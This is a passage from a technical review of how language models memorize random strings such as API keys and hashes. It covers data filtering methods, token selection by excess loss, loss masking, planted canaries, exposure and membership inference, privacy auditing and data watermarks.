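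Unlike noise, learnable text can compete with facts for storage. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into educational web pages. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model memorized almost none of its 320,000 biographies, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the data, but 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

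Size alone does not explain this. The 320,000 biographies contain around 15 million bits if the lists of cities, employers and so on were about as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model could hold about nine times as much.

Gu and colleagues explain the result as a choice about where limited capacity lowers the loss most. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the data, a little extra capacity is worth spending on them only if

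$$r\,v_{\text{bio}} > (1-r)\,v_{\text{web}}$$

Here $v$ is how much that extra capacity would lower the loss on each kind of text. Small models still have a lot to learn from web text, so $v_{\text{web}}$ is high and the capacity goes to web text instead of the biographies. As the model grows, $v_{\text{web}}$ falls and the biographies become worth storing at a lower share. Gu and colleagues found that the critical share falls with model size as a power law. Models also memorized more when the researchers kept only a random subset of the facts or rewrote them more compactly, because each remaining fact then appeared more often.

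By the same reasoning, random strings that never repeat can't take storage from facts in the long run, because storing them never lowers the loss on new text. Junk people do repeat eventually, but in the runs with 50,000 useful people, each useful person appeared almost 300 times as often as each junk person. A well-trained model should therefore store the useful people first. This fits the finding that storage recovered with longer training, although after 1,000 exposures it was still well below the level without junk.

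Random strings could take up a meaningful share of a model's capacity if many of them recurred often enough to be memorized. Allen-Zhu and Li tested junk that appeared a few times at most or tens of thousands of times, but nothing in between. Ten million 128-bit strings contain 1.28 billion bits, about 4% of the estimated capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model. If each string appeared several hundred times, the model would probably store many of them, leaving less room for other things.

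### Source markers in ordinary training

Allen-Zhu and Li compare their marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of each page. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried this in realistic training. They began every document with its source's domain name for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

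This only partly supports the junk experiment. Gao and colleagues used web text already filtered for quality, so there was less junk to separate. The markers also did not improve perplexity, which was 13.3 with them and 13.2 without. When they replaced the web addresses with hashes in further tests, the researchers concluded that the markers help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A hash means nothing the first time it appears, but it can become a useful label if it recurs on every page from one website.

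Other studies found that the kind of marker matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion, but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports the same reduction in training tokens for other detailed markers and none for coarse ones. If the main benefit came from separating good text from junk, as in the biography experiment, a quality score should have helped too.

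Markers can also make a model worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short context. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports this effect in experiments with artificial grammars. A model that can always read the source from a label gets less practice at inferring it from the text.

### When memorizing details is necessary

So far, memorized details have appeared only as a cost. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that accurate learning sometimes depends on them. His model of the data consists of many separate groups of examples, some common and most rare. In a large training set, many groups appear exactly once. A learner can't tell from a single example how common its group is, but on average such groups make up a small share $\tau_1$ of future data. If a learner gets an expected number $n_1$ of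 these one-off training examples wrong, then

$$\text{error} \ge \text{best possible error} + \tau_1\, n_1$$

Suppose 200,000 of a million training examples are the only ones of their kind, and each of those kinds makes up half a millionth of future data on average. If a learner doesn't memorize any of these examples and can't predict their labels from the other data, its error can rise by as much as 10 percentage points. This result assumes that the training labels are correct and that rare kinds together make up a substantial part of future data.

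Feldman's result concerns the labels the learner has to predict. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to details that have nothing to do with the answer. In one of the paper's artificial tasks, each example is a long string of bits. Members of a group share the same values at a few hidden positions, and their other bits are random. The learner has to recognize new members of each group.

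A learner trained on only one string from a group can't determine which bits the group shares. Any bit it discards might be one of them, so it has to keep nearly the whole string, although most of it is noise. With a second string from the group, it could discard every position where the two differ. Brown and colleagues proved that, for this kind of task, any sufficiently accurate learner must retain information about its training data in proportion to the number of examples times their length.

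A learner with too little capacity can't meet this requirement and has a higher error, as Gu and colleagues' small models did when they didn't memorize the biographies. The proof also assumes the learner can't tell which details matter. A language model often can, since it learns the format of API keys and may learn that most never appear again. For a key that won't recur, $\tau_1$ is zero and memorizing it has no benefit. But the hash of a widely used software release looks just like the hash of a private file, and a model that has seen each once can't always tell which will appear again.

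## Finding and removing unlearnable data before training

Developers can remove many random strings before training. Running a model over the data and deleting whatever it predicts worst can also remove learnable text, because the loss can be high either when text is unpredictable or when the model has not learned to predict it yet. Suppose a half-trained model has a loss of 4 bits on a hexadecimal digit in a key and 4 bits on the answer to a physics problem. More training could bring the loss on the answer close to zero, but the loss on each digit of a new key will stay at 4 bits. A filter that uses only the current loss has to keep both or delete both.

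### Rules on characters

The simplest filters avoid this problem by not using a model. *StarCoder* (2023), a paper on a language model for code, found that files in MATLAB and some other languages often held large tables of numbers. Its filter removed files in which fewer than 25% of the characters were letters, though in a trial this rule also rejected many legitimate files in Assembly, a low-level programming language. Separate filters for JSON and YAML, two formats for settings and structured data, removed about 20% of those files but 90% of their volume.

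*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) adds rules for three kinds of encoded data:

- *Base64*, which writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols: an unbroken run of at least 64 such characters.
- *Hexadecimal bytes*: at least eight two-digit values in a row, with separators between them.
- *Unicode escapes*: at least eight four-digit character codes in a row.

A file is removed if a single match is longer than 1,024 characters or if matches make up more than half of the file. These rules catch embedded images and data dumps but miss most individual keys. The invented key has 32 digits without separators, so it matches none of the patterns. A SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has exactly 64 digits and matches the base64 pattern, but one hash is not enough to remove an ordinary source file. A long list of hashes with short file names would be removed. The rule about letters does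 not catch hexadecimal text, because six of the sixteen hexadecimal digits are letters, so random hexadecimal text is about 37.5% letters. Secret scanners look for individual keys by searching for the formats that particular services use.

*OpenCoder* (2024) uses proportions instead. One of its rules removes a file if more than 40% of the characters in its text strings are in words longer than 20 characters. Such files often contain base64 data, hashes or web addresses.

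Removing a whole file also removes the useful code around the encoded data. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore edits the file first. Its general procedure replaces or removes base64 blocks, secrets and personal information, then checks whether the rest looks like machine-generated or mostly numeric code, so a program with one embedded icon can pass. The whole cleaning stage, which also covers many other defects, reduced 7.8 billion files to 7.11 billion.

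Another approach is to measure the entropy of the bytes. In *Binary BPE*, Bommarito (2025) built tokenizers for executable programs and skipped every 8-kilobyte chunk with more than 7.0 bits per byte, since such chunks are probably compressed, encrypted or random. The maximum is 8, and a chunk of random bytes would measure about 7.98. Bommarito filtered only the data used to build the tokenizers' vocabularies, not a model's training data.

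A threshold like this would not work on text. Measured by character frequency alone, random base64 has at most 6 bits per character, random hexadecimal has 4, and English prose has a little over 4, so a page of hexadecimal hashes looks slightly less random than a page of a novel.

### Perplexity pruning

In *When Less is More* (2023), Marion, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's loss could replace handwritten rules for filtering data. They split 7.6 billion tokens of web text into sequences of 2,048 tokens and ranked them by perplexity under a reference model. They then trained new models with 124 million parameters on the bottom, middle or top of the ranking, keeping between 10% and 70% of the data.

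Keeping the sequences with mid-range perplexity worked best. With a 52-billion-parameter reference model, training on the middle 50% improved test perplexity by 0.97% over training on everything, and training on the middle 30% improved it by 0.80%. Keeping the sequences with the lowest perplexity gave the worst results. Better reference models also gave better rankings. A small reference model trained on Wikipedia led to 0.69% better perplexity than one trained on general web text.

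This fits the idea that repetitive text and random text both contain little to learn. But the gains are small, and some may not come from the ranking, because random pruning also sometimes beat the full dataset in models with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment is also a weak test of whether removing random strings helps, since Marion and colleagues had already filtered out documents with too many special characters.

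Averaging over a whole sequence would hide most keys anyway. Suppose a tokenizer splits the invented key into 16 tokens of 8 bits each, and the other 2,032 tokens in the sequence average 4 bits. The key raises the total from 8,192 to 8,256 bits, which raises the perplexity from 16 to 16.4. A sequence of only keys would have a perplexity of 256 and be easy to find. Between those extremes, the ranking can't separate a page with some hashes from a page on a difficult subject.

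### Excess loss

A token's loss can be high because the token is noise or because the model hasn't learned to predict it yet. A second model that has already learned the subject can help distinguish these cases. If it predicts the token well, the model being trained can probably learn to do so too, but if both models predict it badly, the token may be noise.

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, derived a score of this kind, called *RHO-LOSS* (short for reducible holdout loss). They wanted to choose the training example that would most reduce the loss on a holdout set, which is data kept out of training. Training on every candidate to find out would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. The amount by which an example $(x,y)$ helps a model predict the holdout set equals the amount by which the holdout set helps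 it predict the example:

$$L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_t] - L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_t, \mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}]$$

$L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}]$ is the loss on $y$ given $x$ after training on $\mathcal{D}$. $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data used so far and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}$ is the holdout set. Other data can't help predict a fresh random string, so the string's exact score is zero, however high its loss. To make the score affordable, Mindermann and colleagues replace the second term with the loss of a small model trained only on the holdout set:

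$$\text{RHO-LOSS}(x,y) = L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_t] - L[y \mid x; \mathcal{D}_{\text{ho}}]$$

At every training step, RHO-LOSS scores a large batch of candidate examples and trains the model on the top tenth. Choosing examples by high loss alone mostly backfired in image classification with 10% random labels, because it favoured the mislabeled examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, it reached 28% accuracy, while random choice reached 85% and RHO-LOSS 91%. On a million clothing photographs from the web, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random choice.

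The saving in computation is smaller. Scoring an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring ten candidates for each one chosen takes 3.3 times as much as the training itself. On a single machine, the method has to cut the number of steps by a factor of more than 4.3 to give a net saving. For one network on the clothing photographs, it used 2.7 times less computation overall. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) adapts the score to language models, and *No Train No Gain* (2023) tests it on them, counting the computation used for scoring. *RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) reports that *No Train No Gain* found no saving in computation from selecting batches this way.

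Lin and colleagues use the same subtraction on single tokens. For a token $x_i$, the *excess loss* is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_i) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(x_i) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(x_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the loss of the model in training and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ that of a reference model. The training model reads the whole text, but only the tokens with the highest excess loss in each batch contribute to its training loss. Lin and colleagues kept 60% of tokens for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 70% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

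The main difference from RHO-LOSS is the reference model's training data. Mindermann and colleagues train it on a random sample of the same kind of data, while Lin and colleagues use a small, carefully chosen collection. The table shows both scores for four tokens from a mathematics forum, calculated from made-up losses in bits.

| Token | Current loss | Loss after a random sample | RHO-LOSS | Loss after chosen mathematics | Excess loss in Rho-1 |
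|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: a closing bracket | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable: the next term of a derivation | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| One hexadecimal digit of a hash | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| A typo | 11.0 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 13.0 | −2.0 |

Both scores rank the derivation first, whereas selection by current loss would choose the typo first. The typo scores lower under Rho-1 because the reference model is trained on carefully edited text, which contains few typos, so it assigns them even lower probability than the training model does.

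The bracket and the hash digit get nearly the same score, although the model has already learned the bracket and can't learn the digit. Rho-1 trains on a fixed share of tokens, those with the highest scores, so either could be selected if its score is near the cutoff. An extra bracket does no harm because its gradient is almost zero, but a hash digit still produces a large update.

### How many tokens are noise

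Lin and colleagues also tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. They fitted a line to each token's loss and sorted the tokens by its slope:

| Loss during training | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
| Stayed high | 11% |

In the last row, "high" means only that the loss hardly changed and ended above the average, so the 11% is not a measure of noise. It can include hard mathematics that a small model couldn't learn in 15 billion tokens, as well as places where a writer could have continued in many ways. When Lin and colleagues looked at tokens whose loss fluctuated without settling, most came from messy text such as gibberish, custom symbols, timetables and bibliographic references. Others were common conjunctions, word endings and punctuation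 in normal prose.

Only 26% of the tokens showed a clear fall in loss, so selecting 60% of tokens must also include many that the model has already learned or can't learn. Rho-1 therefore reduces training on noise but doesn't eliminate it.

### Noise or topic?

Rho-1 reported large gains over ordinary training. After training on mathematical web text, its 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% on nine tests of mathematics and science, compared with 21.6% for ordinary training on the same text. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 55.8% to 66.2%. In a more general experiment with 80 billion tokens of text, code and mathematics, the average gain across 15 tests was 6.8 percentage points.

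It is unclear how much of this comes from skipping noise. The reference model for mathematics had trained on half a billion tokens of chosen and synthetic mathematics, so it predicted mathematics much better than other text. Lin and colleagues found that most selected tokens were closely related to mathematics. A well-written sentence about the weather also has low excess loss, so training skips it along with the hashes. The loss on unselected tokens rose significantly during training, as expected if the model was specializing.

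A second experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests roughly how much of the improvement came from avoiding unpredictable tokens. They trained a reference model on the mathematical web text itself instead of a specially chosen collection, and kept tokens for which this model had both low loss and low entropy. The loss condition catches typos, where entropy may be low because the model is confident of the correct spelling, and the entropy condition catches hash digits, where entropy is high whichever digit appears. Keeping 60% of tokens raised the average on six tests from 21.5% to 24.8%, a gain of 3.3 points. The reference model trained on chosen mathematics gave a gain of 22.6 points on the same tests. Avoiding unpredictable tokens therefore probably accounts for about a seventh of the improvement, and the choice of subject matter and style for most of the rest. This fraction is approximate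 because the two runs scored tokens differently and removing noise may help more in dirtier data.

Choosing relevant material also appears to help when training on code. In recent work, Tu and colleagues selected high-quality files containing algorithms from those that had already passed their cleaning. After training on 10 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 7.8 points higher on one set of programming tests with the selected files than with the cleaned files alone.

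Other methods change when or where selection happens. *OPUS* (2026) selects data at every training iteration, guided by a held-out validation set. As in Rho-1, someone has to choose the data that guides the selection, and that choice can favour a topic as well as exclude noise. *ssToken* (2025) applies token selection to fine-tuning and argues for moving beyond methods that need a reference model. Guo and colleagues leave the noise in, but first train the model briefly on synthetic sequences, which makes it more robust to noise when it later trains on real text.

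Finzi and colleagues present epiplexity as a theoretical basis for data selection. Their quick estimate from the loss curve closely resembles excess loss, with the finished model as the reference. Unlike Rho-1, this estimate doesn't favour a chosen subject, so it separates noise from structure more cleanly. But it needs a finished training run, so it is better suited to comparing whole data sources than to judging single tokens.

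### Masking the loss or deleting the text

Rho-1 does not delete anything from the text. It uses *loss masking*, which leaves a token in place for the model to read but ignores how well the model predicted it. A developer who finds the invented key in a configuration file has four options:

| Treatment | Model learns from the rest of the file | Model reads the key | Training directly raises the key's probability |
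|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mask its loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replace it with a placeholder | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the file | No | No | No |

Masking can't undo the harm that comes from reading noise. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated this harm from the harm of learning to predict noise. The researchers replaced about 10% of the tokens in web text with wrong ones and trained GPT-2-large, an older model design, on 9 billion tokens. In some runs, the wrong tokens appeared only as *targets* for the model to predict. In others, they appeared only as *context* that the model read before predicting the correct text.

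Random tokens did more harm as targets than as context. On 99.6% of 19,531 held-out passages, the model trained with them as context predicted better than the model trained to predict them. With plausible wrong words chosen by a small language model, the result reversed on 95.1% of passages. A plausible wrong word is easier to predict, so it does less harm as a target, but it misleads the model more about what follows. Yuan and colleagues found that masking the loss at exactly the positions of the wrong words did not reduce the damage from plausible words, but marking those positions in the input removed about 40% of it.

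Hashes are much closer to the random tokens, so masking their loss should remove most of the harm they do. They may do even less harm as context than the random tokens in this experiment, because those overwrote words that the following text depended on, while a hash in a configuration file is part of the original text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared masking and replacement as ways to keep models from learning medical text. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still form useful internal representations of the masked words. Replacing the words with a hidden-token marker prevents this but breaks up the text. Filtering single tokens worked better than deleting documents. With replacement, the largest model's loss on medical text was as high as that of an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation,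 compared with about 30 times less for deleting documents. Breaking up the text matters less when replacing a random key than when replacing medical terms, because the key rarely helps predict anything except later copies of itself.

If masking or replacement covers every key, the model isn't trained to predict the key format and may assign probabilities poorly when a key appears later. A developer could avoid this by leaving some invented keys in the data.

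### Effects on memorization

If the loss on every copy of a key is masked, no training step directly pushes the model to produce it, but training on even one unmasked copy does. Yuan and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's internal activations still encode the identity of masked tokens, so masking gives less protection than replacement.

Few studies measure how pruning noise changes what a model memorizes. Marion and colleagues chose training data by how much of each sequence a reference model had memorized. Keeping the least memorized sequences worked better than keeping the most memorized ones, but never better than using all the data. They measured the new models' perplexity and classification accuracy, but not how much training text those models could reproduce.

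Pruning could even make the remaining keys easier to recover, because the model may see them more often. Marion and colleagues trained their small models on 33 billion tokens regardless of how much data they kept, which meant 4.4 passes over the full dataset but nearly 15 over a 30% subset. A key in that subset would appear more than three times as often during training. Deduplication removes repeated text within the dataset, but it doesn't reduce the number of passes over it.

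Whether excess-loss selection skips or selects a key depends on which model memorizes it first. Suppose the training model has reduced a key's codelength from 128 bits to 100, while the reference model has never seen the key and needs all 128. The excess loss is −28 bits, which puts the key's tokens near the bottom of the ranking, so training tends to skip them before the model has memorized the rest. If the reference model has memorized the key and the training model hasn't, the excess loss can approach 128 bits, and the method selects the key for training. Both effects are predictions from the formula, since Lin and colleagues evaluated their models on benchmark accuracy and loss. Developers who use this method should at least remove keys from the reference model's data.

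## Measuring memorization with planted random strings

Filters miss some keys, and a developer can't know which ones or how often each occurs in the training data. To measure how readily a model memorizes such strings, researchers therefore plant their own. A *planted canary* is a random string that someone adds to the training data on purpose, named after the canaries that warned miners of gas. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

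1. Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Draw one string of this format at random.
3. Insert it into the training data a known number of times.
4. Train the model exactly as one would train the final version.
5. Compare the model's codelength for the canary with its codelengths for strings of the same format that never entered the training data.

Before training, nothing distinguishes the canary from the other possible strings. If the trained model assigns it a clearly higher probability than the others, the inserted copies must be the cause.

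### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues turn the comparison into a number called *exposure*. Let $R$ be the set of all strings of the chosen format, ranked so that the string with the lowest codelength has rank 1. The exposure of a canary $s$ is

$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

There are $10^9$ nine-digit numbers, so the maximum exposure of a nine-digit canary is $\log_2 10^9$, or about 29.9 bits. In one experiment, such a canary had an exposure of 3 after a single pass over a small collection of financial news, which puts it at about rank 125 million. Someone who guessed numbers in the order the model ranks them would reach the canary after that many guesses, compared with 500 million on average without the model. After three passes the exposure was 8, or about rank 4 million. A fully memorized canary has the maximum exposure and rank 1, so the first guess is right.

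In another example, the canary was 281265017, and the model gave the whole sentence a codelength of 14.63 bits. The second-ranked number differed by one digit, and its sentence had a codelength of 18.56 bits. The canary ranked first among a billion numbers, yet its sentence had a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. The model's most probable first digit was 0, so simply asking it to continue the sentence would have produced a different number.

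A canary's exposure is at least its number of memorized bits, and can be much higher. By Grünwald's counting argument, at most $2^{L}$ strings can have a codelength of $L$ bits or less, so a canary with a codelength of $L$ bits has a rank of at most $2^{L}$. Its exposure is therefore at least $\log_2 |R| - L$, which is its number of memorized bits. In the example, the exposure is at its maximum, but the model may have memorized as few as 15.3 of the 29.9 bits.

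A string that was never in the training data can still have a high exposure by chance. Half of all such strings have an exposure of at least 1 bit, one in eight has at least 3 bits, and in general a fraction $2^{-k}$ has at least $k$ bits. An exposure of 3 bits for a single canary is therefore weak evidence of memorization, so researchers usually plant many canaries or repeat the training.

Long strings have too many alternatives to rank them all. Comparing the canary with a million random alternatives can measure exposure only up to about 20 bits. To estimate higher values, Carlini and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the codelengths of the sampled strings and extrapolate. The estimate can exceed the maximum possible exposure, but it predicted extraction well. A search algorithm recovered every nine-digit canary with an estimated exposure above 33 and none with one below 31. For a 128-bit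 key, the extrapolation extends much further beyond the sampled strings, so an estimate of 100 bits should not be treated as an exact measurement.

### What the first canaries showed

Most of the models in *The Secret Sharer* were small by today's standards and used older designs. One had only 600,000 parameters and was trained on 5 megabytes of news containing a single invented social security number. It completed the number when given the first few digits.

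Exposure rose while the model was still improving on new text and peaked when its loss on that text was lowest. The model therefore began memorizing the strings before *overfitting*, the usual explanation for memorization, in which a model trains for so long that it gets worse on new text. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as weight decay and dropout, did not prevent extraction. Neither did compressing each parameter from 32 bits to 8.

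Carlini and colleagues succeeded in reducing memorization with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one example can change the model. They clipped each example's gradient and added noise during training. This kept the estimated exposure at 3.6 or below, compared with 31 for the ordinary model. The best private model had a test loss of 1.26, compared with 1.17 for the ordinary model.

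They also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. A canary inserted 10,000 times among billions of word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, which is far too low for extraction. (How repetition and the size of the training data affect memorization is the subject of the next section.)

Models also memorized real secrets. Carlini and colleagues trained models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, an American energy company whose correspondence became public during an investigation. They extracted three of the ten social security and credit card numbers in these emails. One was a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits. They could not extract a credit card number with an exposure of 36 bits, because this was well below the maximum of about 53 bits for a 16-digit number. Exposures are therefore comparable only between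 strings of the same format.

### Extraction, exposure and membership inference

Researchers can test a canary in three ways. *Extraction* tries to make the model produce it. *Exposure* ranks it among the random strings that could have been chosen instead. *Membership inference* tests whether it was in the training data, usually by checking whether its loss is below some threshold. Researchers usually measure the success of membership inference by the share of inserted canaries it detects when it wrongly flags 1% of the canaries that were not inserted.

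| Test | Access needed | Result needed for a nine-digit canary | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction by prompting | Generated text | Right digit chosen at every step | Others can recover the string |
| Exposure | Probabilities for chosen strings | None, since it is a graded scale | How much easier the string is to guess |
| Membership inference | Probabilities for the exact string and for controls | About 6.6 bits of exposure at a 1% false alarm rate | The model trained on the string |

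The 6.6 bits follow from the definition of exposure, since one uninserted string in a hundred reaches $\log_2 100$ bits by chance. The threshold is the same for a 128-bit key, while extraction requires the model to have memorized nearly the whole key. Membership inference can therefore detect traces of memorization far too weak to recover the string. With many canaries, it can also detect a small average shift that would be undetectable in any single canary.

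The weaker requirement also makes the result less informative. *SoK*, a survey of memorization research (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), points out that membership inference shows that a model has memorized something about a text but not what. Extraction shows what the model has memorized, but it underestimates how much, because a better method might recover more. For example, with access to probabilities, Carlini and colleagues' search found a fully memorized nine-digit canary in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion.

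### Why the strings should be random

Completing a passage of natural text word for word does not prove that a model saw it in training. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes ten experiments conducted in one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 210 billion tokens. In one experiment, the model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although none had appeared verbatim in its training data. But a model that completes a random key must have seen it, because the chance of guessing 128 random bits is $2^{-128}$.

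Random strings also provide a fair comparison group, because anyone who knows their format can generate any number of new ones from the same distribution. Membership inference needs texts that the model has not seen, and for web text researchers often used pages published after the training data was collected. These pages differ from the training data in vocabulary and subject, which alone can let a test tell the two groups apart. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) reports that most attacks on language models do no better than guessing once these differences are removed.

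Rossi and colleagues test finished models without planting anything, using hashes, shortened web addresses and cryptocurrency wallet addresses already in the training data as canaries. An Ethereum address, for example, has 160 bits, so a newly generated one will almost certainly not match any address in the data. They found tens of thousands of such identifiers in the Pile and Dolma, two public training collections. By comparing these with newly generated ones, they could tell which parts of the collections a model had trained on, without false positives. But the method shows only that the model saw an identifier somewhere, and many hashes are published in more than one place. The tester also can't choose how often each identifier occurs.

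### The worst case and the typical case

Private data rarely looks like random characters, so a test on random canaries might be a poor measure of how much a model memorizes medical notes or personal messages. Carlini and colleagues already recommended using canaries very unlike the training data to approximate the worst case and canaries similar to it to approximate the average case.

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that random canaries do not measure even worst-case memorization well. Developers who planted them reported little memorization, while other researchers extracted training text from similar models by looking for whatever was easiest to extract. Panda and colleagues therefore designed canaries to be as easy to memorize as possible. Each one is an ordinary passage followed by a single secret token. In the strongest version,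 the token is new and occurs nowhere else in the data, so no other text raises its probability and the canary's effect is easier to detect.

When canaries were inserted into about 36 million tokens of fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-0.5B, membership inference detected 49.6% of the new-token canaries at a 1% false alarm rate, but only 4.2% of canaries that ended in a random token. Canaries with rare tokens or unlikely token pairs were also easier to detect than random ones. Bordt and Pawelczyk found a similar order in pretraining. Canaries with rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by those with tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and then those with random tokens. They could detect even rare-token canaries that appeared only once in training, while loss-based membership inference on ordinary text detected nothing.

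The improvement matters most for checking differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small chance of failure. Panda and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 4$, a factor of about 55. They then used membership inference to work out a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, so the true value lies between that bound and 4. Across four training setups, the lower bound averaged 0.97 with new-token canaries but 0.09 with random canaries, which is almost no evidence of leakage.

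All canary tests can only prove a lower bound on how much a model leaks, so the model may leak more. Canaries that use new tokens give the best lower bound on the worst case, but real data such as email doesn't contain tokens created only for the test.

To measure the typical case, the canaries should resemble the private data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared several canary designs by fine-tuning Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on the Enron emails with LoRA. For each design, they inserted 3,000 canaries of 60 tokens and kept another 3,000 as controls. The designs included random tokens, real emails held out of training, and sentences with invented names, addresses and phone numbers. Their own design used text written by a language model at a high *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely words more common.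 The resulting text reads somewhat like an email but is hard to predict.

With fewer than 30 copies of each canary, random tokens were harder to detect than the high-temperature text. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that text too far from what the model knows may be hard to learn with a small adapter. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that an adapter first has to overcome a pretrained model's poor predictions of random tokens. The best canary design also depended on the test, so a canary chosen for one test may be wrong for the other. Membership inference worked best on very unusual text, while extraction, in which the model had to continue the first 50 tokens with the next 10, worked best on moderately unusual text because the model could predict part of it anyway.

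The objection to random canaries mostly does not apply to credentials. Real API keys are random strings in a fixed format, so an invented key placed in an ordinary configuration file is both random and realistic. It can be used to measure how well a model memorizes a typical key of that kind, if it appears in the training data as often as real keys do.

### When only the output is public

Some organizations fine-tune a model on private records and publish only *synthetic text* that it generates. The model may then memorize a canary well without any of it appearing in the published text, because a model asked for film reviews, for example, is unlikely to produce random characters.

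In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) compared how well canaries can be detected from a model and from the synthetic text it generates. They used Mistral 7B, an open model, fine-tuned on film reviews or news articles. They scored each test by the chance that an inserted canary ranks above one that was left out, where 50% means guessing. With access to the model, they reached 91% to 99.9%. With only the synthetic text, their best results were 74% for film reviews and 68% for news, which they obtained by counting word pairs in the text. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as detectable from the synthetic text as from the model.

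Stranger canaries were easier to detect in the model, but very strange ones became undetectable in the synthetic text. Meeus and colleagues therefore combined an ordinary beginning, which the model is likely to write, with an unusual ending, which it has to memorize. For film reviews, these mixed canaries scored 76%, compared with 67% for canaries that were equally strange overall but unusual throughout. The gain is modest, since completely ordinary canaries scored 74%, and for news the best mixed design scored only 2 points above the fully unusual one.

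Mitchell and colleagues later developed a much stronger test, which fine-tunes a second model on the synthetic text and looks for the canaries in that model. As in subliminal learning, many slight changes in the text can add up in the second model, even if none is visible in a single passage.

### Data watermarks

An author can also plant a random string in published work to find out later whether a company trained on it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, call this a *data watermark*. The author draws one random string $s$, adds it to every document in a collection and publishes them. To test a model, the author compares its loss on $s$ with its loss on many other strings $r$ drawn in the same way:

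$$p = \Pr_{r}\left[\text{loss}(r) \le \text{loss}(s)\right]$$

If the model never saw the documents, $s$ is another random draw, and the chance of a $p$ below 0.05 is at most 5%. Exposure equals $-\log_2 p$, so a $p$ of 0.05 corresponds to 4.3 bits. An author would want a much stricter threshold before accusing a company.

Wei and colleagues often express the result as a *Z-score*, the number of standard deviations between the loss on the watermark and the average loss on the other strings. Marking more documents lowers the loss on the watermark, but in small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more than about 200 documents added little. Longer strings make a given difference in loss easier to recognize, because the loss is averaged over the string's characters and so varies less from one random string to another. More training data weakened the watermark in a model with 70 million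 parameters but hardly affected it in one with 410 million.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea at full scale on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, using hashes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that were already in its training data. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the 341 billion training tokens. One SHA-512 hash, which has 128 hexadecimal digits, was more than 10 standard deviations from the average after only 12 occurrences. Two others occurred often but gave weak results because most of their copies were in a single document, so they appeared in fewer separate training steps. The threshold of 90 is an estimate from one model and a few hashes, so it isn't a general rule.

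The test requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. A developer can also find and delete a long random string that appears on every page of a website. As an alternative, Wei and colleagues replaced some letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, in a random pattern that readers can't see. The test detected this pattern about as well as a random string of 20 characters, but detection became weaker when several authors used the same method, and a developer can remove the pattern by converting the characters back.

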